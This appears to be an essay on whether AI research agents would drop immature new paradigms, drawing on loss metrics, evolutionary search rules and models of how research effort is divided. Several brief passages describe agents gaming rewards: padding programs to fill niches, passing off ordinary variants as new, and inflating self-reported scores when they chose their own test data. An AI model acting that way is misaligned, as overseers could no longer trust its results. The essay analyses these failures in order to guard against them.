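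Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is $-\ln 0.5$, or 0.69. If it gives 0.1, the penalty is 2.30. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average penalty over all $N$ tokens of a test text:

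$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}).$$

A Chinese account of Pachocki's post, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems one after another. The geometric mean probability of the correct next token was 37 percent at a loss of 0.99 and 47 percent at 0.76. These comparisons are rough because OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens after GPT-4, and the figures may not correct for this, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

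Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but objects to using it alone as a limit, partly because it takes no account of reinforcement learning. In that second stage of training, a model practises tasks such as writing code and learns from the rewards it gets. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. The Chinese column 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, reports these figures:

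| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 149 |

An agent that judged OpenAI's models by loss would have picked GPT-4.5 and recorded no progress between GPT-4o and o3. Yet Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as showing that nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that capability still rose among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. It rose about half as fast as it did among the best open-weight reasoning models overall, with an error range of 35 to 75 percent of that rate.

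Loss is even less useful for judging a system that doesn't predict text. The formula needs a probability for each next token, and a program that plans a robot's movements or searches for proofs may not produce any, so it may have no score. Other systems get a misleading score. Researchers can usually calculate only an upper limit on the loss of a text diffusion model, so the published figure may be worse than the true one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a very capable model could be built never to use the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. They describe this as a way for a company to cheat, but an honest newcomer with an odd vocabulary could get the same score.

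A capability index treats different methods more equally, since it scores only a system's answers and not how the system reached them. But most of its tests are written questions. A new kind of system that reasons well but can't yet read English would score close to zero, while a text predictor gets its reading ability from pretraining. The new system's developers would have to give it language before they could show that it was good at anything else.

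Using a measure as a limit has nearly the opposite effect on newcomers from using it as a target. A laboratory that funds whatever lowers the loss has no reason to fund a system that has no loss. If governments or companies capped the loss, such a system would escape the cap, and laboratories would have a new reason to work on it. Larsen and colleagues ask what would happen if a company began training models to do something other than predict the next token, such as fill in hidden words. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's similar worry that a cap on pretraining would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning.

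People can evidently change the measure, and they do when it stops tracking what they want. The second premise is therefore true of many agents in 2026, but it need not be true of automated research in general. A better measure may not be enough, though, since the agents in the shadow evaluations gave up their boldest ideas even without a benchmark to optimize.

### Reviving what was dropped

Cheap research labour might rescue many neglected ideas. Fishman and Hancox-Li give an example that an agent could test in an afternoon. A unit in an ordinary neural network computes $f(\sum_i w_i x_i)$, where $f$ is a non-linear function. In a biological neuron, the branches that receive the signals also transform each one before the cell adds them up, which is closer to $f(\sum_i w_i\, g_i(x_i))$. Fishman and Hancox-Li note that adding this step would often mean changing one line of code, but that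 it hadn't been widely adopted.

Ziming Liu and colleagues tried a related design in 2024, the Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which learns a separate function for each connection. It did well on some small scientific problems but trained slowly, and later comparisons mostly favoured ordinary networks. Most neglected ideas would probably do no better. But an agent can find that out with little effort, and it can store the code and results for another agent to try again later. When a human team gives up on an idea, much of the know-how is lost as its members move on.

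According to 虎嗅网, a researcher on the pretraining of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra said that their own algorithm had worked only after Codex, the company's AI coding agent, suggested a change. This is one person's account, but it describes the kind of help that an immature rival paradigm needs.

Other ideas need new hardware as well as labour. Spiking neural networks, whose units send brief pulses only when their inputs change, have been around since the 1990s and should use much less energy than ordinary networks. Fishman and Hancox-Li attribute the networks' lack of success largely to the difficulty of running them on standard hardware. Agents could write software for spiking networks, but someone would still have to manufacture chips suited to them.

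Most newcomers can run on existing chips, but proving that they work at full size is expensive. Suppose a laboratory has $20 million a year. Developing one idea costs $99,000 in researchers' time and $1,000 in computing for small tests. One idea in ten gets a large run, which costs $1 million. The laboratory can develop 100 ideas a year and pay for ten large runs. Now suppose agents cut labour costs to $1,000 per idea, while computing costs stay the same.

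| | People | Agents, large run for one idea in ten | Agents, ten large runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas developed | 100 | 196 | 5,000 |
| Large runs | 10 | about 20 | 10 |
| Spent on labour | $9.9 million | $0.2 million | $5 million |
| Spent on small tests | $0.1 million | $0.2 million | $5 million |
| Spent on large runs | $10 million | $19.6 million | $10 million |
| Ideas that get a large run | 10% | 10% | 0.2% |

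Labour has become 99 times cheaper, but if one idea in ten still gets a large run, the laboratory can develop only about twice as many ideas. If it keeps to ten large runs, it can develop 50 times as many ideas, or 5,000, but 4,990 of them never get a large run. The laboratory then has to rely far more on small tests to choose between ideas, and a slow starter does worst in those tests.

The laboratory could do better by spending some of the money on tests of intermediate size. For the same $20 million, it could develop 1,000 ideas, test 80 of them in $100,000 runs, and still pay for ten large runs. These tests would catch newcomers whose advantage appears at the intermediate size. A newcomer that overtakes the incumbent only at the largest size would still need luck or a sympathetic manager.

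Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, discusses a more extreme case, in which AI takes over AI research while the supply of chips hardly grows. His *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture of experts reduces the computing needed by a factor of 1.1 at $10^{20}$ operations and by a factor of 4 at $10^{25}$. In the past, training runs kept growing after someone discovered a method, so the method had time to reach the size at which it was most useful. With a fixed supply of chips, training runs wouldn't grow enough for that to happen.

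Davidson thinks this would reduce overall progress only slightly, because companies probably measure their gains every few months, and computing doesn't grow much in that time. In another of his hypothetical examples, correcting for a year's growth lowers the measured efficiency gain from about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. His view seems reasonable for the average of many improvements, but it is less reassuring for a single newcomer that needs a run a thousand times larger than anyone will give it. The third premise therefore looks plausible for ideas that need scale, but rather doubtful for those that mainly need development.

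### Would people have kept more?

People also drop newcomers when they choose careers, review papers and allocate funding. The best evidence on careers in this field comes from *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, which follows 5,359 researchers who published at the ICML or NeurIPS conferences in the ten years before deep learning took over. For each year up to 2022, the study scores a researcher's persistence from 0 to 100 by comparing the text of their new papers with that of their earlier ones. Someone who began using deep learning on a problem they had already worked on would score lower, because the measure picks up changes of method as well as topic.

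Researchers who had already succeeded or belonged to established teams moved away from their old work more slowly. From 2013, ten extra points of persistence were associated with about 0.3 more papers a year at the two conferences, but also with a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower. Before 2013, persistence had almost no association with citations. These associations are small, and the model behind the citation result explains only about 3 percent of the variation. Researchers also choose how persistent to be, so the study can't show that sticking to old topics caused the lower rank.

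Successful researchers who are slow to adapt make it harder for newcomers, because they review papers and train students. But persistence also kept neural network research going in the 2000s, when Hinton and LeCun continued with a method that most of their colleagues had given up on. After 2012, similar stubbornness kept some people working on kernel methods. Scientists who persist despite poor benchmark scores protect both good and bad ideas, so a field that wants to keep good ideas that develop slowly may have to tolerate bad ones too.

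*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* cites several studies in which grant panels marked down novel proposals, and another in which journals favoured novel manuscripts, so an unusual project may have more trouble getting funded than getting published. Supporters of a new approach can also set up their own venue, as LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others did in 2013 when they founded ICLR for deep learning. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found in 2019 that after a star scientist dies, outsiders often move into the field with different ideas.

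This variety is probably the best argument for the fourth premise. Suppose each research group has a 1 percent chance of sticking with a particular weak newcomer. If 300 groups decide independently, the chance that at least one sticks with it is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or 95 percent. If all 300 rely on copies of one agent that judge the idea identically, the chance falls to about 1 percent, even though no group has become stricter. Human groups aren't fully independent either, because they read the same papers and apply to the same panels. If they amount to only 20 independent decisions, the chance is 18 percent.

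Investors have also backed alternatives to current language models without waiting for them to win on benchmarks. LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is working on world models (systems that learn to predict how a physical situation will develop). In March 2026 the company, which had no product, announced that it had raised about $1 billion from backers including Jeff Bezos's investment firm. A few months earlier, the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed led a $475 million investment in Unconventional AI, which is designing energy-efficient computers partly inspired by the brain.

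Those sums could pay for many large runs. But LeCun had won a Turing Award, and Naveen Rao, who co-founded Unconventional AI, had already sold two AI companies. A graduate student with the same ideas would probably not have raised a thousandth as much. LeCun's world models are also neural networks trained by backpropagation, so investors who fund them are diversifying within deep learning.

Nobody seems to have given people and agents the same set of immature ideas and counted how many of the ideas that were slow to develop each group kept. Until someone does, the fourth premise is a reasonable guess with less direct evidence than the other three.

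### The moving bar

Even a newcomer that survives has to catch up with an incumbent that keeps improving. OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed collection of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an independent evaluator, fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

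Suppose a new kind of text predictor has a loss 0.05 higher than the incumbent's. If the newcomer's loss falls by $u$ a year and the incumbent's by $v$, the newcomer catches up after $0.05/(u-v)$ years, provided that $u$ is larger than $v$.

| | Incumbent's gain per year | Newcomer's gain per year | Time to catch up | Total gain the newcomer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rate of progress | 0.022 | 0.05 | 21 months | 0.09 |
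| Only the incumbent speeds up | 0.156 | 0.05 | Never | – |
| Newcomer speeds up fourfold | 0.156 | 0.20 | 14 months | 0.23 |
| Both speed up about sevenfold | 0.156 | 0.355 | 3 months | 0.09 |

If automation speeds up the newcomer and the incumbent equally, the newcomer has to improve just as much as before to win, and it gets there sooner. If automation speeds up the newcomer only fourfold and the incumbent sevenfold, the newcomer has to improve two and a half times as much. These comparisons assume that both improve linearly. That won't hold for long, because the loss can't fall below its irreducible part, but it is good enough to show that relative speed matters most.

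Automation may help the incumbent more, because agents have seen more examples of its code and can test small changes to it with existing tools. But a newcomer has more obvious faults left, and automated labour is most useful for fixing those.

The acceleration has more than one possible explanation. A LessWrong commenter in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, AI's help may have had little to do with the sudden change. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he reports that OpenAI admits its test set is small. If the acceleration is a burst of delayed progress, it could end, and the newcomer in the second row might then catch up.

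A rapidly improving incumbent could also harm newcomers by making scientists less likely to consider them. Kuhn thought scientists take rivals seriously mainly when the old paradigm is in trouble. With machines that could readjust Ptolemy's circles overnight, sixteenth-century astronomers would have had better tables and less reason to consider a moving Earth.

Pachocki, by contrast, thinks that AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, like the recent burst in mathematics, according to Lorica. Some of those might be new paradigms. But if OpenAI looks for them by measuring loss, it will mostly find better ways to predict text.

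### Mathematics as a test

AI has recently produced new ideas in mathematics, a field where a computer can check the result. One example concerns the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about puzzles in which each variable takes one of a fixed number of colours, and each rule links two variables so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. It states that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which almost all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which almost none can.

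OpenAI released an AI's proof in October 2026, along with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. In Scott Aaronson's essay *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for years, says the proof uses a completely new construction. The next month, according to 虎嗅网, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis written with Claude in about 17 million lines of Lean. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it a day later.

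These results count against any version of the argument in which AI can't come up with unfamiliar ideas. They also show that an automated system can follow an unfamiliar approach to the end without a benchmark to reward it along the way. Lean accepts a valid proof whatever school of mathematics it comes from, and a new proof doesn't have to outscore a leading method.

But Lean gives no partial credit, so a brilliant proof with one step missing fails just as a hopeless one does. This protects immature approaches in one respect, because a greedy rule can't rank two candidates that have both failed. The AI has to choose some other way, such as by judging which looks more promising, and in these cases its judgment was good enough. In machine learning, an immature system gets a score straight away. An agent can drop it for scoring 91 percent against the incumbent's 94, which is easier than judging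 its promise.

Checking even a very long mathematical proof also takes little computing compared with training a large language model, and a proof that works doesn't need a second test at a thousand times the size. A new proof doesn't displace existing theorems, so there is no Kuhn loss either. The successes in mathematics are therefore good evidence that agents could invent new learning systems, but weak evidence that laboratories would give those systems enough time and computing to mature.

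Both proofs also answered questions that people had already recognized as important. A proof checker can't be used to reward someone for asking a good question. For 24 years there would have been no proof of Khot's conjecture to check in Lean, although complexity theorists spent much of that time working out what would follow if it were true.

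## Search rules that protect slow starters

Researchers in evolutionary computation were losing slow starters because of low early scores long before anyone built a research agent. Their programs keep a population of candidates, copy the better ones with random changes, score the copies and repeat. If only the leaders get copied, any line of candidates that scores badly for a few rounds before improving dies out. Researchers have developed several rules to prevent this, all of which use computing that could have gone to the leaders.

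### Rewarding what is new

The most radical rule, novelty search, ignores progress towards the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested it on simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the goal. An ordinary search scored each network by how close its robot was to the goal when time ran out. In the hard maze, dead ends led close to the goal, while the real route passed much farther from it. A network that steered its robot onto the start of the real route therefore scored badly, and the search dropped it.

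Novelty search scores a robot by how far it stopped from where other robots stopped. If $x$ is its stopping place and $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest stopping places of current robots and of unusual earlier ones, its novelty is the average distance to them:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x, \mu_i).$$

Once many robots have stopped in a dead end, stopping there earns very little reward, so the search spreads out until some robot happens to reach the goal.

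| Runs that solved the maze | Novelty | Closeness to the goal | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the hard maze, favouring the robots that got closest to the goal worked no better than choosing at random. Lehman and Stanley had designed that maze to mislead, but novelty search also did better at teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Its robots covered 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres for the ordinary search.

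The last row of the table shows that novelty search depends on a limited space. With two outer walls gone, a robot can wander into endless empty space, where it keeps finding new but useless places to stop. A research agent could game a reward for novelty in the same way, by producing endless strange programs that do nothing. Lehman and Stanley expect particular trouble with pattern classification, because it has nothing like walls to limit the possibilities. A program that sorts 10,000 pictures into ten classes can give $10^{10{,}000}$ different sets of answers, almost all of them worthless. Novelty search also doesn't reward refining a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley suggest handing its best finds to an ordinary search, or rewarding novelty and progress together.

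### Niches and islands

A milder rule keeps the score but limits which candidates compete with each other. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune, introduced one version, called MAP-Elites. The user picks some features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides each into ranges. Two features with ten ranges each give 100 cells, and the search keeps the best candidate it has found in each cell. A new candidate only has to beat the one already in its cell, so a tall, light robot can survive even if short, heavy ones walk much better. Mouret and Clune suggest that this helps because a good design in one cell often descends from a mediocre design in another, though they warn that their data are preliminary. The drawback is that if the search chooses evenly among 100 full cells, it spends only 1 percent of its trials modifying the current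 best candidate.

Island models divide the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally copy each group's best members to its neighbours. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent whose database of programs draws on both ideas, but doesn't explain how the database works. The agent found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best, a method from 1969. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), the open-source system OpenEvolve puts each new program on its parent's island, then assigns it to a cell in that island's grid, which keeps the program with the higher score. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) uses much the same arrangement.

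AlphaEvolve also lets the user set increasingly hard tests, and a program moves on to the next one only if it did well enough on the earlier ones. This saves a lot of computing, but a slow starter may fail the first short test, and then having its own cell would not help it.

Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) tested in *CodeEvolve* whether the niches themselves make a difference. The task was to pack 32 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. Their system beat AlphaEvolve's published sum of 2.93794 when it used MAP-Elites, but not when it simply kept the highest scorers. But the best sum they report is 2.93957, less than 0.1 percent higher, and this was one geometry problem, so the test gives little indication of how much niches would help a new kind of learning system.

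### Competing with others of the same age

Gregory Hornby's age-layered population structure, from 2006, groups candidates by how long the search has been working on them. Fresh random candidates enter the bottom layer at regular intervals. Each layer except the top one has an age limit, and a candidate that exceeds it must win a place in the next layer or be discarded. If the limits are 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds, a design in its fifth round competes only with designs that have had ten rounds or fewer. In Hornby's tests on antenna design, the method produced better antennas than the ordinary evolutionary methods he compared it with.

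Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to protecting a candidate because it is immature. In this example, however, the oldest designs get only about a fifth of the computing if the five layers are equal in size. The protection is also incomplete, because a design that needs 100 rounds to become good must still compete successfully after 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds against newcomers that develop faster.

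Hornby's method counts a design's age from its oldest ancestor, so a modified copy of an old design can't pass as new. This works less well when a language model writes the candidates. When asked for a completely new design, the model can write out a standard Transformer from memory. That program enters the youngest layer at age zero and beats the designs that really are new, because it already includes years of other people's tuning.

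### Giving some candidates a long trial

Successive halving, which repeatedly drops the worse part of a group, works badly for slow starters if the first cut comes too early. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, point out that a fixed budget can cover many short trials or a few long ones, and that people usually don't know beforehand which is better. Their method runs several schedules, each making its first cut at a different point.

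*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example in which no candidate gets more than 81 units of training and each cut keeps the best third. A unit might be an hour on one chip. The formulas in *Hyperband* then give these five schedules:

| Candidates at the start | Units each before the first cut | Total units |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 405 |
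| 34 | 3 | 363 |
| 15 | 9 | 351 |
| 8 | 27 | 378 |
| 5 | 81 (no cut) | 405 |

All five schedules together take 1,902 units, 4.7 times as many as the first alone. In general, the total is at most the number of schedules times the budget of one. Running them all guards against a badly chosen first cut. Li and colleagues report that Hyperband was 5 to 30 times faster than popular rival methods on various tuning problems. Those problems involved choosing settings for known kinds of program, where early scores are probably a better guide than they are for a new paradigm.

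A newcomer that trails for about the first 20 units and then takes the lead would probably survive only in the last two schedules, which hold 13 of the 143 candidates. Hyperband assigns candidates at random, so a single newcomer has a 9 percent chance of landing in one of those two schedules. A team could make things worse by entering a hundred near-copies of the incumbent, which would take up most of the long trials. It makes more sense to put a suspected slow starter in the last schedule deliberately, and Li and colleagues advise using past experience where there is any. None of the schedules will help a newcomer that needs 200 units to take the lead.

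### Dividing up a research community

A scientific community has to make a similar choice about how to allocate researchers instead of computing. Philip Kitcher asked in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) how it should divide them between a promising approach and a less promising one. Suppose approach A succeeds with probability $0.8(1 - e^{-n/20})$ when $n$ researchers work on it, approach B succeeds with probability $0.3(1 - e^{-n/10})$, and the outcomes are independent. The field has 100 researchers and needs only one approach to succeed.

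| On A | On B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| 75 | 25 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

Everyone can agree that A is better and still want some people on B. The last 25 researchers to join A raise its chance of success by little more than one percentage point, because the first 75 have already done most of what can be done. The best split is about 77 on A and 23 on B, but the exact number hardly matters. The first ten people on B provide about three quarters of the gain over putting everyone on A.

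Kitcher argued that ambition can produce a good division of researchers even if none of them cares about the community. Suppose each approach has an equal prize, which the researchers on it share if it succeeds. With all 100 on A, each can expect 0.8 percent of a prize, while the first to move to B can expect 2.9 percent. People keep moving until 26 are on B, which is very close to the best number. A hundred copies of one agent, each told to pick the approach most likely to succeed, would all stay on A, so whoever runs them has to set the split.

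The case for a split depends on B having a reasonable chance. If B's ceiling is 0.03 instead of 0.3, a 75/25 split gives 0.787, which is slightly worse than putting everyone on A. In that case, B should get only a handful of people. If a funder reserves a quarter of the money for B, some people working on A will also start describing their work as B.

In models published in 2007 and 2010, Kevin Zollman studied how much researchers should tell one another. The scientists in these models choose between two methods of uncertain value, use whichever looks better on the results they have seen, and share their own results with some of the others. In a simplified version with doctors, an old treatment is known to cure 50 percent of patients, and a new one actually cures 51 percent. Ten clinics try the new treatment on 100 patients each. There is a 25 percent chance that they cure fewer than 500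 of the 1,000 patients. If every clinic sees every result, all ten may then return to the old treatment, and nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If each clinic hears only from its two neighbours, more of them see misleading results, but all ten are much less likely to give up at once. Zollman found that sparser communication made a community slower to settle but more likely to settle on the better option.

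His real-world example was stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s and were right.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that the benefit of sparse communication appears only when there are few researchers, small samples and little difference between the options. Outside these narrow conditions, it mostly slows a community down. They warned against using the model to tell real scientists to talk less.

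Their reply seems right about the model. When two treatments differ by one patient in a hundred, choosing the wrong one also does limited harm. New paradigms often have few researchers and noisy early results, so the narrow range may suit them better than medicine. But a bigger difference is that each option in Zollman's model has a fixed success rate. The model can therefore show how a community gives up a good method after bad luck, but not how a method that is worse now becomes better with work.

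Experiments with agents also favour moderate contact. On the circle-packing problem, Assumpção and colleagues compared islands that exchanged programs around a ring, islands that all exchanged programs with each other, and islands that exchanged none. Only the ring beat AlphaEvolve's total, again by a tiny margin, and the fully connected islands did only slightly better than the isolated ones. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared eight workers that shared one population with eight that each started afresh after every attempt. They ranked the programs against human entries in machine-learning competitions. After 72 hours, the workers that shared averaged the 76th percentile. The others averaged the 65th, about the same as a single worker with a memory.

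Hambardzumyan and colleagues also compared the eight sharing workers with a single worker given the same total computing. The eight did slightly worse at first, apparently because they spent the early hours building a varied population, but by 144 hours of GPU time they were 7.5 points ahead. An evaluator who stopped the comparison after the first few hours would have preferred the single worker.

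### Different code, same paradigm

Niches protect a new paradigm only if they separate it from the old one. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves programs for searching documents, assigns each program to a cell by its length and its edit distance, the number of characters that would have to change to turn it into other programs in the population. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) also uses code length and edit distance, along with performance. An agent can change a program's length and edit distance by renaming variables and adding lines that do nothing. Ten copies of one Transformer, padded to different lengths, could fill ten cells. A kernel method and a neural network with the same length and edit distance would compete for one cell, and the better-tuned program would win it.

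Large rewrites aren't a reliable sign of a new approach either. On the three problems Assumpção and colleagues examined closely, 86 to 94 percent of the language model's edits replaced at least four fifths of the parent program. They say someone would still have to judge whether such a rewrite changed the underlying strategy. The same caution applies to *FML-bench*'s finding that agents with more varied programs did no better.

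Assumpção and colleagues recommend score and running time as features. A weak program then keeps its cell unless another with a similar score and speed does better. This protects slow starters and hopeless programs equally.

The maze experiments suggest that a useful niche groups systems that behave similarly. Lehman and Stanley divided the hard maze into a coarse grid and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. Even with only 16 squares, novelty search usually found the way out, though it took about three times as long. When they instead treated robots as identical if they stopped at the same distance from the goal, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. Unlike robots in the same square, robots at the same distance from the goal could be at opposite ends of the maze. Grouping systems by benchmark score has the same problem, because two completely different systems can both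 get 80 percent.

The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the number. Suppose two classifiers each get 200 of 1,000 pictures wrong. If they share 190 mistakes, they probably work in much the same way, but if they share only about 40, as expected by chance, they probably rely on different features of the pictures. However, comparing mistakes on an existing benchmark can't reveal differences that appear only on problems outside it.

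A niche for a new paradigm must therefore depend on how a system works and which problems it is meant to solve. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe one possible basis, a list of six principles that the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1998 for networks modelled on the brain. One is that a connection should learn only from local information, which rules out backpropagation. Ordinary networks satisfied two of the six at the time and have come little closer since. A niche for systems that satisfy, say, five of them would exclude every padded Transformer. It should also have its own tests, since paradigms differ on which problems are good ones. In AlphaEvolve, scoring programs by several measures often improved results even on the one measure that mattered. Novikov and colleagues suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to have different structures and so give the language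 model more varied ideas.

A MAP-Elites user must choose the features before the search begins, but nobody can list the features of a paradigm that doesn't exist yet. A person or another language model would therefore have to be able to open a new niche during the search. An agent could exploit this by describing an ordinary variant as a revolution. One check is to remove the supposedly new part and run the system again. If the system works just as well, it belongs in the old niche.

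### A fair trial for a newcomer

Suppose a laboratory's new image classifier gets 91 percent on everyday photographs and its incumbent gets 94. Before comparing them, the laboratory should tune both equally. If scores vary across settings with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 100 tries will be about 2.5 points above average, and the best of 5 about 1.2. An incumbent with 100 tries would therefore lead a newcomer with 5 by about 1.3 points even if the two designs were equally good. Equal numbers of tries still favour the incumbent, because its standard settings reflect years of earlier work. Also testing the newcomer against an early version of the incumbent would partly correct for this.

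The newcomer's progress matters more than a single score, so two classifiers with the same score today can deserve very different treatment. If the newcomer scored 70, 82, 88 and 91 percent in successive weeks, its weekly gain is halving, and on that trend it will approach 94 percent without passing it. If it scored 85, 87, 89 and 91, it is gaining two points a week and will overtake the incumbent in two more weeks if that continues.

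The laboratory should also look for tasks that the incumbent can't do, and write down what the newcomer can't do. The record for this invented classifier might look like this:

| Problem | Incumbent | Newcomer | Reason for the newcomer's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 94% | 91% | Still improving |
| Photographs taken in fog | 55% | 80% | – |
| Learning a new object from five pictures | No | Yes | – |
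| Estimating the chance that an answer is wrong | Yes | No | Nobody has tried |
| Running on a phone | Yes | No | Tried, and far too slow |

The last two rows list what the laboratory would lose by switching today. A loss counts less against the newcomer if nobody has tried to recover it than if people have tried and failed. If the newcomer wins, the laboratory can still use the table to see what to try to recover. Without such a record, people may fully acknowledge a loss only after somebody has repaired it, as Van Vleck did in physics.

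Supporters of the newcomer may have picked fog because their classifier is good at it. It is safer if someone with no stake in either the newcomer or the incumbent chooses the tasks before seeing any results, and asks whether anybody needs them done.

Hiding the test answers from the agents matters just as much. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues let agents choose their own test data and report their own scores, the agents' average after 72 hours was around the 56th percentile, about the same as after 24 hours. When the answers were hidden, the test set was fixed and a separate program did the scoring, the average was the 76th percentile. They attribute most of the difference to lucky data splits, but in one case a bug produced perfect scores and ruined the rest of the search. In a MAP-Elites grid, a program with a false perfect score would keep its cell permanently, so no slow starter could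 take it.

Finally, the laboratory should fix a stopping date before the trial begins. It might allow 200 more hours and then stop unless the classifier has reached 93 percent on everyday photographs or 90 percent in fog. Feyerabend's objection that any time limit is arbitrary still applies, but setting the date in advance keeps it from depending on people's disappointment or hope when the results come in. The laboratory should keep the code, the settings and the table so that someone with a new idea or more computing can continue from there. Supporters can dodge the date by renaming the project, but Hornby's way of counting age would also help here if a renamed project kept the age of its oldest part.

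### What protection costs

Most ideas that a laboratory protects will never mature. Suppose it has 10,000 hours of GPU time a month and reserves a tenth for new ideas, at 100 hours per trial. That allows 120 trials a year. If 3 in 100 such ideas eventually beat the incumbent, the laboratory can expect three or four successes a year, at about 3,300 hours each, and around 116 failures. If only 3 in 1,000 do, each success takes about 33,000 hours on average, and a whole year's trials have a 70 percent chance of producing nothing. In the second case, the reserve could be worth having only if a success is worth more than three months of the laboratory's entire computing.

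Taking away a tenth of the incumbent's computing budget sets it back by less than a tenth. If its loss falls with computing $C$ as $C^{-0.05}$, a 10 percent cut raises the loss by a factor of $0.9^{-0.05}$, or about half a percent. A company in a close race might refuse to give up even that much. A public research funder that isn't trying to release the best model soon has less reason to refuse.
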